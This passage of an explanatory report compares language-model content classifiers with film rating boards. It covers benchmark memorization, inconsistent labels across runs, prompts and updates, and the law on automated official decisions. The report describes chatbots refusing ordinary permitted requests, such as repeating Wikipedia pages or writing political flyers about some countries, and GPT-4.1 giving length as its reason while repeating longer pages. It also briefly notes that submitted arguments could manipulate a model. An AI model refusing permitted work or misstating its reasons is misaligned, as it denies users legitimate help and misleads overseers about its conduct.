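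The French results show that raw accuracy can be misleading. French authorities rated 72% of these films for all ages, so a model could score 72% by always guessing that rating. Eight of the nine models scored lower, and 95% of the models' errors were too strict, which suggests they applied a standard from elsewhere. The prompt listed each country's possible ratings but not its guidelines, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about each system. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model applies a board's written standard.

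It is also surprising that a model could do so well without details such as the lack of blood in *Black Panther*. Perhaps dialogue is usually a good indication of how violent or sexual a film is. Or the models may have identified the films and reproduced their ratings from training data, since the ratings are easy to find online. The prompt included an instruction not to use outside knowledge, but that is hard to enforce.

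Nayeem and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the films' plots, but not their ratings. Given only the title and year of 50 films, five models wrote plot summaries and other descriptions that scored almost as well as those based on the full subtitles, and all five identified genres better without the subtitles. The models had clearly learned about many of these films in training. The ratings test left out the titles, but a few character names would often be enough to identify a famous film.

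The collection includes films released as late as 2026. Comparing each model's scores on films from before and after its training would show how much memorization contributed. Gemini's 89% agreement with the Australian board would be much better evidence that it can classify films if it held for films absent from its training data.

The "correct" ratings came from IMDb, a film database, not directly from the boards. For a film such as *Rocketman*, which Australia's Review Board lowered from MA 15+ to M, the model's score depends on which decision the database recorded.

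The researchers also compared the models' answers with the minimum ages recommended by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents. Gemini's answers were within a year of the recommended age 81% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 79%. But 51% of Gemini's answers were below the recommended age, while 48% of Sol's were above it, so Gemini tends to be lenient and Sol strict.

In one part of the benchmark, which depends much less on memory, the models had to find the exact subtitle lines that contained different kinds of bad language. Researchers often score such tasks with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of true items found. Sol and Gemini both scored above 99% for the strongest swear words, so either could probably count the 434 uses of strong language in *Anora*, but they scored 40% and 52% for mild obscenity. The smaller models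 were much less reliable even with strong swearing.

### Where benchmark answers come from

Most safety classifiers have never been tested against a board's decisions. Their makers report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples, each with an answer. A high score means the classifier usually agrees with whoever supplied those answers.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in three ways. The larger version scored 46% on an internal test. Its F1 was 83% on a public moderation dataset from 2022 and 79% on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot.

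The internal score may be better than it looks, because the model had to apply several policies to each item and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the company's label for every policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right only 46% of the time. The model's accuracy on any one policy cannot be calculated without knowing how many policies there were.

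Some of the model's "errors" on the two public tests may come from the model and the labellers correctly applying different standards. For ToxicChat, OpenAI gave the model a short prompt adapted from its own policies, but the labellers had not worked from that prompt. For the 2022 dataset, OpenAI had to adapt one of its policies because its rules had changed since people labelled the examples.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on where the labels come from. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), OpenAI's moderation system and Llama Guard had an average F1 of 0.92 on a synthetic set of examples. They scored 0.77 and 0.74 on a collection drawn from ten datasets labelled by people. A synthetic example is probably a clearer case of hate speech than most real posts, because it was created only to illustrate hate speech.

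Cleaning the data also removes hard cases. Mazzoni and Failla tested exact rule selection on sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy, but excluded 175 sentences that broke more than one part because their test allowed only one answer. They also dropped all the posts labelled hateful from another dataset, keeping only the offensive and normal ones. These choices are reasonable for a controlled experiment, but a board has to classify a film even if it fits two categories.

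A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases, even when the labels are perfect. A classifier that is right on 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones would score 94% on a benchmark where nine in ten cases are easy. It would score about 60% on the Oversight Board's cases, which are nearly all hard.

Some benchmarks use experts. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests whether models can apply moderation rules to images and text. Language models helped draft its cases and suggest provisional answers, but experts settled the final labels through review or adjudication, which is closer to how a board works. However, a single final label does not show how much the experts initially disagreed, and without a measure of that disagreement nobody can tell how high a good score should be.

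## Whether language models treat like cases alike

A language model may label the same post differently on different runs because, unlike a rating tool with fixed rules, it picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece, and at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one.

Randomness is only one reason like cases may get different labels. The operator may have laid out the prompt differently, or the post may be about another group or in another language. A rival platform may use another model, or the supplier may have updated the model between the two decisions. Researchers have tested the effect of each of these, and a model that does well on one test can do badly on another.

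### The same post twice

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They ran every combination of model and prompt three times at a temperature of 1. The median kappa between repeats was high, at 0.91, but for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.80.

Models generally label difficult material less consistently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a test in which seven open models labelled texts from 14 studies ten times each. Labels tended to change more often in the harder studies. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 were much more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

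Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more consistent, but some still change between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models as general-purpose judges, not as moderators, and found that this setting cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from rounding differences and how the supplier's computers group requests. Dedicated moderation software may be more consistent. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the variance of a moderation service's results over three repeats stayed below 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 0.03 at most, which matters only for posts very close to the threshold.

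Average agreement can be high even when the responses to a few cases depend largely on chance. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the text of several Wikipedia pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", but it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. Two people who requested that page would get the same outcome only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

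An operator can reduce variation between runs by running the classifier several times and taking the majority label. It can also store the first label and reuse it for every identical post. Storing labels guarantees a perfect score on a test of identical posts, but it makes the first random result permanent and doesn't help with a post that differs by one word.

### The same post in a different prompt

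Reiter and colleagues also compared 12 reasonable prompt designs. They asked about offensive language and hate speech together or separately, swapped the order of the questions, sent tweets singly or in batches of six, and sometimes asked for a confidence score. The tweets and definitions stayed the same, but the median kappa between two designs for the same model was only 0.76.

Some of these effects were large enough to matter to a platform. Sending tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. For hate speech, batching raised the share in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

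The form of a question also affects people's answers. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of a questionnaire. The share of tweets labelled hate speech varied between versions with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for people and 5.1 for models. For offensive language, the figures were 3.3 and 4.6. The comparison is rough because people and models weren't given identical versions. But asking about hate speech and offensive language together made people label fewer tweets offensive and models label more. A board therefore can't test a new form on its staff to learn how a model will respond to it.

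Reiter and colleagues warn that a model's stated confidence is no substitute for testing several designs, though their results are a little more favourable to it than that warning suggests. Stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement between designs by an average of only 5 to 6 points, slightly less than it differed from the rate of agreement between repeats. However, asking for a confidence score changed some of the labels.

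The experiment did not reword the policy or the tweets, so it can't show how much paraphrasing them would affect the results. *Policy-as-Prompt* lists sensitivity to a prompt's structure and formatting as a concern. An operator that moves a paragraph of its policy should probably test the classifier again, even if the meaning hasn't changed.

### Another group or another language

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases and, in most cases, a call to act. As a result, some sentences differed only in the group they attacked. Seven moderation systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.79 for race, but 0.58 for class and 0.56 for education.

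Whether it is inconsistent to score groups differently depends on the policy. Many hate speech rules protect race and religion but not political opinion or education, so a classifier that applied such a rule correctly would give these groups different scores. OpenAI's moderation service gave sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81 and sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.42, which may reflect such a rule. The researchers deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so nobody can say which differences were mistakes.

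The differences they found in thresholds are harder to justify. Mistral Large tended to label a sentence about Christians as hate speech once its own score for the sentence reached about 0.4, but the score had to reach about 0.5 for a sentence about Asians. Two such sentences scoring 0.45 would usually get different labels, although most policies protect both groups.

Evidence on language is much thinner. Dai and colleagues translated 3,121 English Wikipedia pages into Chinese and asked DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat both versions. It refused 2.5% of the English pages and 2.7% of the Chinese ones. On topics that Chinese authorities censor heavily, it refused about 31% of pages in each language.

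The subjects refused differed between the two languages, even though those totals look consistent. Requests in English were refused more often on freedom of speech and liberalism in China, and requests in Chinese more often on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. Two versions of a classifier could each block 30 out of 100 posts without blocking any of the same ones, so a test of consistency across languages has to compare individual posts.

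### Another model

Moderation systems disagree widely about the same text. In the test by Fasching and Lelkes, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores exceeded 0.2.

The scores exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because each system has its own scale. OpenAI's service appears to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so if both gave a sentence 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. Fasching and Lelkes also treat a wide spread of scores within one system as a sign of inconsistency, but the sentences varied in severity and target, so a good classifier should spread its scores. Mistral's service gave nearly everything a similar high score, including more than 0.99 for positive sentences about white nationalists,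 which OpenAI's service scored 0.02.

The sentences were synthetic, and the models date from 2024. Reiter and colleagues found a similar gap on real tweets with some newer models. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

Models can disagree even when they are equally accurate, a situation called predictive multiplicity. Suppose three classifiers each label ten posts:

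| | Posts 1–6 | Post 7 | Post 8 | Post 9 | Post 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 80% |
| Model B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 80% |
| Model C | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 80% |

An operator that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one model, but its choice of model decides what happens to posts 7, 8 and 9. The models give conflicting labels to these three posts out of the ten, and any two models disagree on two of the ten. A majority vote would correct the labels on all three posts but not on post 10, which the models all give the same wrong label.

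In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how often retraining an earlier generation of classifiers changed their decisions. They trained the same model on the same data 40 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published one. These versions disagreed among themselves on 34% of test posts, including some on which all the human labellers had agreed. The share was 35% for posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for sexist posts.

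Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The comparison is too strong, because any two versions disagreed on only 8.3% of posts, which better indicates what would happen if a platform retrained its classifier once. The 34% figure can only rise as researchers add more versions. The split on disputed posts was also far from even, with about 86% of the versions giving one label on a typical post and 14% the other. If every disputed post split that way, two single versions would agree on 76% of them, and two panels of five versions, each voting by majority, would agree on about 96%.

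The classifiers were also weak, with the published version right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four datasets. Greater accuracy limits how often classifiers can disagree. Two classifiers that each mislabel 2% of posts can give different labels to at most 4%.

### The same service after an update

Dai and colleagues built a system that repeats the same requests every week or two to detect changes the supplier hasn't announced. From July to September 2025, it sent the 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation service for labelling and to chatbots with an instruction to repeat the text. Most of the results therefore concern chatbot refusals.

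GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. Most of the difference comes from refusals that cited length, which made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those, the rates were about 1.2% and 1.1%, so the drop may not reflect a large loosening of policy. However, the stated reason may not be the real one. GPT-4.1's refusal to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs cited length, but the model repeated longer pages on other subjects.

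Some of the most striking changes involve very few pages. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, but each topic had at most ten pages, so the increase was at most four pages. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% because of two pages.

Random variation could produce changes that small, so the researchers ran some abortion pages 100 times. GPT-4.1 had never refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular checks, but it refused the page in 75% of these runs. If the refusal rate had always been 75%, the page would have had less than a 2% chance of passing even three checks in a row. The model had therefore probably changed, though nobody outside OpenAI knows why.

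The moderation service is the only classifier in the study. Its results changed for 92 pages (2.9%), probably because of an update after July 2024, since the service otherwise stayed constant between published versions. More pages changed label than the service now flags, which is about 75.

### Criticism of governments

In a different kind of test in March 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and limericks against the leaders and institutions of ten places, repeating each request five times. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them.

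The test measures when a chat model refuses to write something, so it doesn't show how a classifier labels other people's writing. A model that won't write a flyer against a king might still correctly label one as permitted.

The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The average conceals very different models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
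|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against King Charles and all five against Donald Trump, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule covered any political figure, "regardless of country".

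The Oversight Board considers these cases alike because human rights law protects political criticism everywhere, and it sent the requests from Australia. But each flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned, which could reasonably suggest that the user was there, and a flyer that is harmless in London can lead to prison in Bangkok. This risk is a weaker reason to refuse a limerick, and the models did refuse limericks less often than flyers.

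Speech laws don't fully explain the refusals either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The models may be responding to how politically sensitive a subject seems. The test covered only ten places, which the Board chose deliberately, so it can't separate the effect of political sensitivity from that of the law.

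### Whether consistency is a merit

The argument for machine consistency is that a single fixed classifier removes the luck of which reviewer handles a case. If two people post the same joke and different moderators handle the posts, one may lose an account because of who was on duty. Split board decisions involve similar luck. A classifier's consistent errors are also easier to correct than random ones.

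The argument against using one model everywhere is that it repeats its errors everywhere, a problem researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose three platforms each wrongly remove 5% of permitted posts. If their errors are independent, all three will remove the same permitted post 1 time in 8,000 (0.05³). If they share a model, this will happen 1 time in 20. The total number of errors is the same, but with a shared model they all fall on the same people, who can't post the removed material on any of the three platforms.

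Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one arbitrary decision need not wrong anybody, and that the moral problem begins when the same arbitrary system repeatedly shuts out the same people. Gomez and colleagues take the stricter view that restricting speech because of a random seed is unjust in itself, even if the decision is correct. They would accept disagreement that came from clear, explicable differences in reasoning. By that standard, a split board that publishes both opinions would be acceptable, but two copies of a classifier that differ by chance would not.

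A national board is a kind of monoculture too, since its ban applies in every cinema in the country. But a foundation model (a general model on which other companies build products) isn't limited to one country. The Oversight Board worries that a restriction built into such a model could spread to every product that uses it and be hard for customers to override. Its own results suggest that this hasn't fully happened, because even two of Google's Gemini models behaved differently.

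The complaint about monoculture also conflicts with Fasching and Lelkes's complaint that different systems give different answers. Making every system agree would resolve their complaint but worsen the monoculture. The conflict is less serious if each decider's duty is to apply its own rules consistently. Two platforms with different policies may reasonably treat the same post differently, but two applying the same law should not.

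### Precedent and model updates

One way to keep a classifier consistent is to tie it to past decisions. The classifiers Jev and Laya used similar past cases only as guidance. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, go further and let the cases decide. Their system, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, works like this:

1. A model turns a post into a short structured summary that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word.
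2. Software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each case that is similar enough casts one vote for its own label. Every case has its own threshold for "similar enough", which is higher where the risk is only implied.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

In tests on posts that set men and women against each other, up to 86.8% of the posts the system assigned to a given risk level belonged there, and it found up to 90.1% of the posts that belonged at a given level.

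This is only part of what lawyers mean by following precedent. A court can distinguish an earlier case by explaining why one difference matters. The software stores the reasons for each decision but doesn't use them to choose a label for a new post. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it and a post that quotes one with approval may be similar enough that the software retrieves the same cases for both, although they need opposite labels.

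The design does make a policy change easier to trace, because Lu and colleagues relabel the cases and leave the model unchanged. In their dataset, a policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. If the same proportion of the library changed, someone would have to relabel about 8,000 cases, and decisions under the new policy would be only as consistent as the relabeling.

An operator that replaces its model must decide what to do with the old model's decisions. If it leaves them in place, two identical posts may have different labels because one is a month older. If it runs the new model on everything, posts that people had good reason to think were settled may disappear. Boards mostly leave old ratings alone until somebody asks for a new one, partly because rewatching thousands of films would be impractical. Software can practically recheck old decisions, but if an update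 changed 3% of the ratings that the IARC tool issued in 2024–25, nearly 12,000 would change at once.

A cautious operator could record which version of a model made each decision. It could also run the old and new versions on the same fixed sample and have people examine every label that changed, but this requires access to the old version. An operator can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but one that rents a model depends on the supplier to keep it available and unchanged. GPT-4.1's refusals, for example, appear to have changed while its name stayed the same.

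## Whether a machine may lawfully make the decision

A public board needs legal power for everything it does. The Australian Classification Board can ban a film because Parliament gave it that power, and a court can set the ban aside if the board exceeds the power, ignores something the statute requires it to consider, or treats the applicant unfairly. These rules are part of administrative law, which governs people who exercise the state's authority.

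Legal limits on who or what may make the decision mostly don't apply to private companies. Studios submit films to CARA voluntarily, and Meta removes posts under terms its users have accepted, so someone who objects usually has to rely on a contract the company wrote. CARA could replace its panel of parents with software without any legislature's approval.

The BBFC is a private company, but the Video Recordings Act 1984 gives its certificates for discs legal force, which is why the dispute over *Manhunt 2* reached the High Court. Other laws impose a few public duties on private companies. European data protection law limits automated decisions about people, whoever makes them, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and to involve qualified staff in deciding complaints. These laws affect how a platform applies its rules but leave it largely free to choose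 those rules.

### Whose decision it is

English courts considered a similar problem a century ago, when local councils licensed cinemas. One council allowed its cinemas to show only films that the British film board had passed. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), the court held this unlawful because the council had handed its power to a private body. A few years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, the court accepted a similar condition because the council could make exceptions, which meant it could rely on the board's judgement and still make the final decision itself.

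The Parliament of Australia's *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Amendment (Classification Tools and Other Measures) Act* (2014) also allows the minister to approve rating tools. It treats an approved tool's ratings as decisions of the Classification Board, unless a rating breaches a condition of the tool's approval. The board can revoke any of the tool's ratings, but the old rating lasts until the new one takes effect.

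This settles who has the authority, but responsibility is less clear. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts Australia's federal bills. According to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), software needs express legislative authority to make an official decision, and somebody must carry ultimate responsibility for it. For rating tools, the board carries that responsibility. But the board and its delegates checked only about 1% of the IARC tool's ratings in 2024–25, so nearly 390,000 ratings legally count as the board's even though neither it nor its delegates checked them.

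A computer's output may not legally be a decision unless a statute makes it one. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43. The official didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office later said it had never decided to waive the interest.

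In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act expressing it. The official had sent a letter but had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that computers already make official decisions without human thought, and argued that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter that anyone would read as a decision. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

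Applied literally to a language model that rated films by itself, the majority's test would mean that the films had no ratings, because nobody had reached a conclusion about them. This would be so even if a distributor had already printed an M on its posters. The judges probably didn't intend to go that far. They called the circumstances unusual and accepted that their test might not suit every issue. The case also concerned one official's mistake with a template, not a system designed to make decisions. Still, Kerr's approach seems better for automated ratings because it protects people who rely on what an agency tells them. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article about the case, also calls for a flexible, modern reading of "decision". Australia's approved tools avoid the problem because the statute treats their ratings as decisions.

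### Fixed rules and discretion

An official who has discretion must be willing to use it. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, officials refused to give government equipment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal and held that officials may adopt a rule as long as they will listen to anyone with something new to say.

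If a rating tool's questionnaire doesn't ask about comic treatment, the tool will give a film like *Mickey 17* the same rating as a grim film with the same deaths. Under OPC's guidance, parliamentary committees should check whether software would apply fixed criteria inflexibly to decisions that depend on individual merits. Agencies should also take legal advice before they automate anything that requires judgement, which surely includes deciding whether a film's violence is "moderate".

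Discretion still exists with approved tools, because a company can take an unusual title to the board instead, and the board can replace a tool's rating. But somebody has to notice that a title needs that discretion. Using a tool also removes no discretion where the guidelines fix the result, as they do for paid loot boxes and simulated gambling.

A language model can take account of tone and context, so it is less rigid than a questionnaire. An operator could let distributors submit arguments to the model. That would formally satisfy the duty to listen, but it would give distributors a way to manipulate the model, which may treat their arguments as instructions.

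### A fair hearing and an unbiased decider

Fairness normally requires officials to hear from a person before they decide against them. The Parliament of Australia's *Industry Self-Classification and Other Measures* Act (2023) gives that protection to accredited classifiers but not to the owners of tools. The two differ in other ways as well:

| | Accredited person | Approved tool |
|---|---|---|
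| Power to ban a title | none | must be able to refuse classification |
| Before the board revokes a rating | written grounds and seven days to respond | no notice required by the Act |
| After repeated revocations | possible retraining after two in a year, possible loss of accreditation after three | no fixed number, but the minister can withdraw approval |

The tool's owner learns the new rating only after the board has made it, according to Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool*. The owner might still be entitled to a hearing, because Australian courts generally presume that officials must hear people before harming their interests, unless a statute clearly excludes that duty. The board could reply that Parliament created the seven-day notice and amended the rules for tools in the same Act, but didn't extend the notice to tools.

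One reason for the difference is that an accredited person can lose their job over revocations. Another is that the board revoked more than ten IARC ratings a day in 2024–25, so individual hearings would take a lot of work. But the Act doesn't require notice to a film's distributor in either case, even though the distributor may lose part of its audience. The distributor gets a hearing only if it employs the classifier, and then only through that person.

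The difference between people and tools in the power to ban is harder to defend. An accredited person who tries to ban a film can lose their accreditation and be barred for up to five years, yet a tool must be able to ban films. The requirement was presumably meant to stop tools from rating forbidden material R 18+. A tool could avoid that by sending the film to the board unrated, which is roughly what the law expects of a person.

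Fairness also means that nobody should judge their own case. Australian courts ask whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably suspect the decision-maker of bias, so an objector doesn't have to prove actual bias. A board member who also worked for Netflix would almost certainly have to step aside from rating a Netflix film. But Netflix uses its own tool to rate its films, and the law treats those ratings as the board's.

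A court would probably reject a challenge on this ground, because the Act lets the minister approve a tool whoever owns it and gives the board the final decision. The same conflict of interest can arise without software, since an accredited person may also work for the distributor. Software has the advantage that its rules exist before it is used on a particular film, and officials can test them. But the owner can still adjust the rules or the tags in its own favour.

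The audits give little sign that Netflix has rated its content too low out of self-interest, since the board mostly lowered the ratings it changed. Self-interest more plausibly explains the low ratings that checkers found among the IARC tool's decisions, because developers answer the questions about their own games. The Spherex tool is more independent because it rates other companies' films. But the Australian Government described Spherex as managing distribution and ratings for industry clients, so it also has an incentive to satisfy its customers.

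### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision and decisions authorised by law. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says regulators had already warned that reviewers must not routinely apply the recommendation.

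The EU's Court of Justice considered a harder version of this question in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a bank received a poor score and refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

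The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank that refused the applicant might not be able to explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, denied having decided anything.

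Article 22 and *SCHUFA* will not usually apply to a film rating, because it is a decision about a film, not an identifiable person. They are more relevant when a platform's software closes a user's account, especially if the user earns a living from it. But the reasoning in *SCHUFA* is useful for classification generally, because the court looked at what determined the outcome rather than who formally made the decision.

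Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involved no "meaningful" human involvement. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to automate a wider range of significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's religion or political opinions. These limits could matter to a platform that automatically suspends people over their posts, since posts often reveal both.

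### Staff who confirm the software's flags

The BBFC's officers decide the ratings for HBO Max titles after an AI tool flags scenes. How the officers use those flags determines whether they or the tool make the decision in practice.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers practical tests for whether a person is making the decision in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer must understand the system's limits, consider the relevant evidence, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. People who only enter data don't count, and neither do the system's designers. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because most decisions are never checked. By these standards, the people who tag scenes for a rating tool aren't deciding its ratings, and neither is the Australian board when it checks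 1% of them afterwards.

Suppose a tool flags eight minutes of a 100-minute film and an officer watches only those eight. The officer decides how strong the flagged violence is, but the tool alone has decided that nothing in the other 92 minutes matters. If it missed a suicide scene, no person would correct the mistake. An officer who watches the whole film can correct it, but may be less alert than one watching without flags.

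Experiments suggest this is a real danger. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

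A study of students in a simulator is weak evidence about experienced film officers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) is a closer comparison. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale, showing them suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and these misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. The very experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the inexperienced ones.

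People may defer to other people as much as they defer to software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no evidence that people followed advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. BBFC managers approve most of their officers' recommendations, so some of the deference probably comes from seeing any answer first. The problem is more serious with software because one tool can give every officer the same wrong first answer.

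A high rate of agreement between officers and flags can't show who is deciding, because the officers may be careless or the tool may be good. The BBFC could find out by secretly removing ten correct flags and checking how many of those scenes the officers still found. If they found nine, they would clearly be deciding for themselves, but if they found two, the tool would be making much of the decision, even if an officer signed the rating. Few organisations seem to have reached this stage, and ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

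### Rules for official software in Canada and Australia

Canada's federal government regulates its own systems through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Unlike Article 22, it covers software that only assists an official, so departments can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Under the 2023 version, departments assign each system one of four levels based on the impact of its decisions. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, where the effects are usually brief or reversible, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Before launch, departments must test for bias and publish an impact assessment. GCcollab Wiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists a further revision planned for 2025.

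The directive doesn't cover Canadian film ratings, which the provinces handle, but its levels would suit them. A board can quickly correct a PG that should have been an M. A ban can make it a crime to sell a work, and the publisher may never recover the lost sales. A board that followed the Canadian approach could therefore leave the lower ratings to software but require people to decide on bans.

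Australia still has no general law on automated official decisions, despite the failure of Robodebt. From the mid-2010s, this government system averaged people's annual income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight, and used the estimates to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The scheme was unlawful mainly because an average doesn't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. An official doing the same calculation by hand would also have been wrong, but automation allowed the mistake to be repeated far more times than an official could have managed.

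In 2023 a Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The government held a public consultation that ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), but it was still consulting in September 2026. That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require transparency, a fast right to review, and human oversight of high-risk decisions (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support it.

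Parliament is authorising automation one scheme at a time. In August 2026 it passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. The bill expressly allowed software to make decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement, and critics at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warned that this could include deciding how much support a person needs. The Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives more routine examples, such as processing claims and payments. It also describes an amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This notice may help people understand a system, but it gives them little time to get a bad one changed.

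### Whether existing law is enough

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American administrative law can accommodate machine learning without much change. US courts let Congress delegate power if it supplies a principle to guide the delegate, and an algorithm needs a precisely stated objective before it can run. Courts are more suspicious of delegation to private parties, who may serve their own interests, but an algorithm has no interests. When courts decide how much of a hearing someone deserves, they weigh what the person could lose, the risk of error and the cost of more procedure, so software that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost does well on that test.

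The argument is strong as long as officials choose the objective and check the results. It is weaker when a distributor builds the tool, because the distributor has interests even though the software does not. Australian officials help developers program a tool's logic and test its accuracy before approval, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

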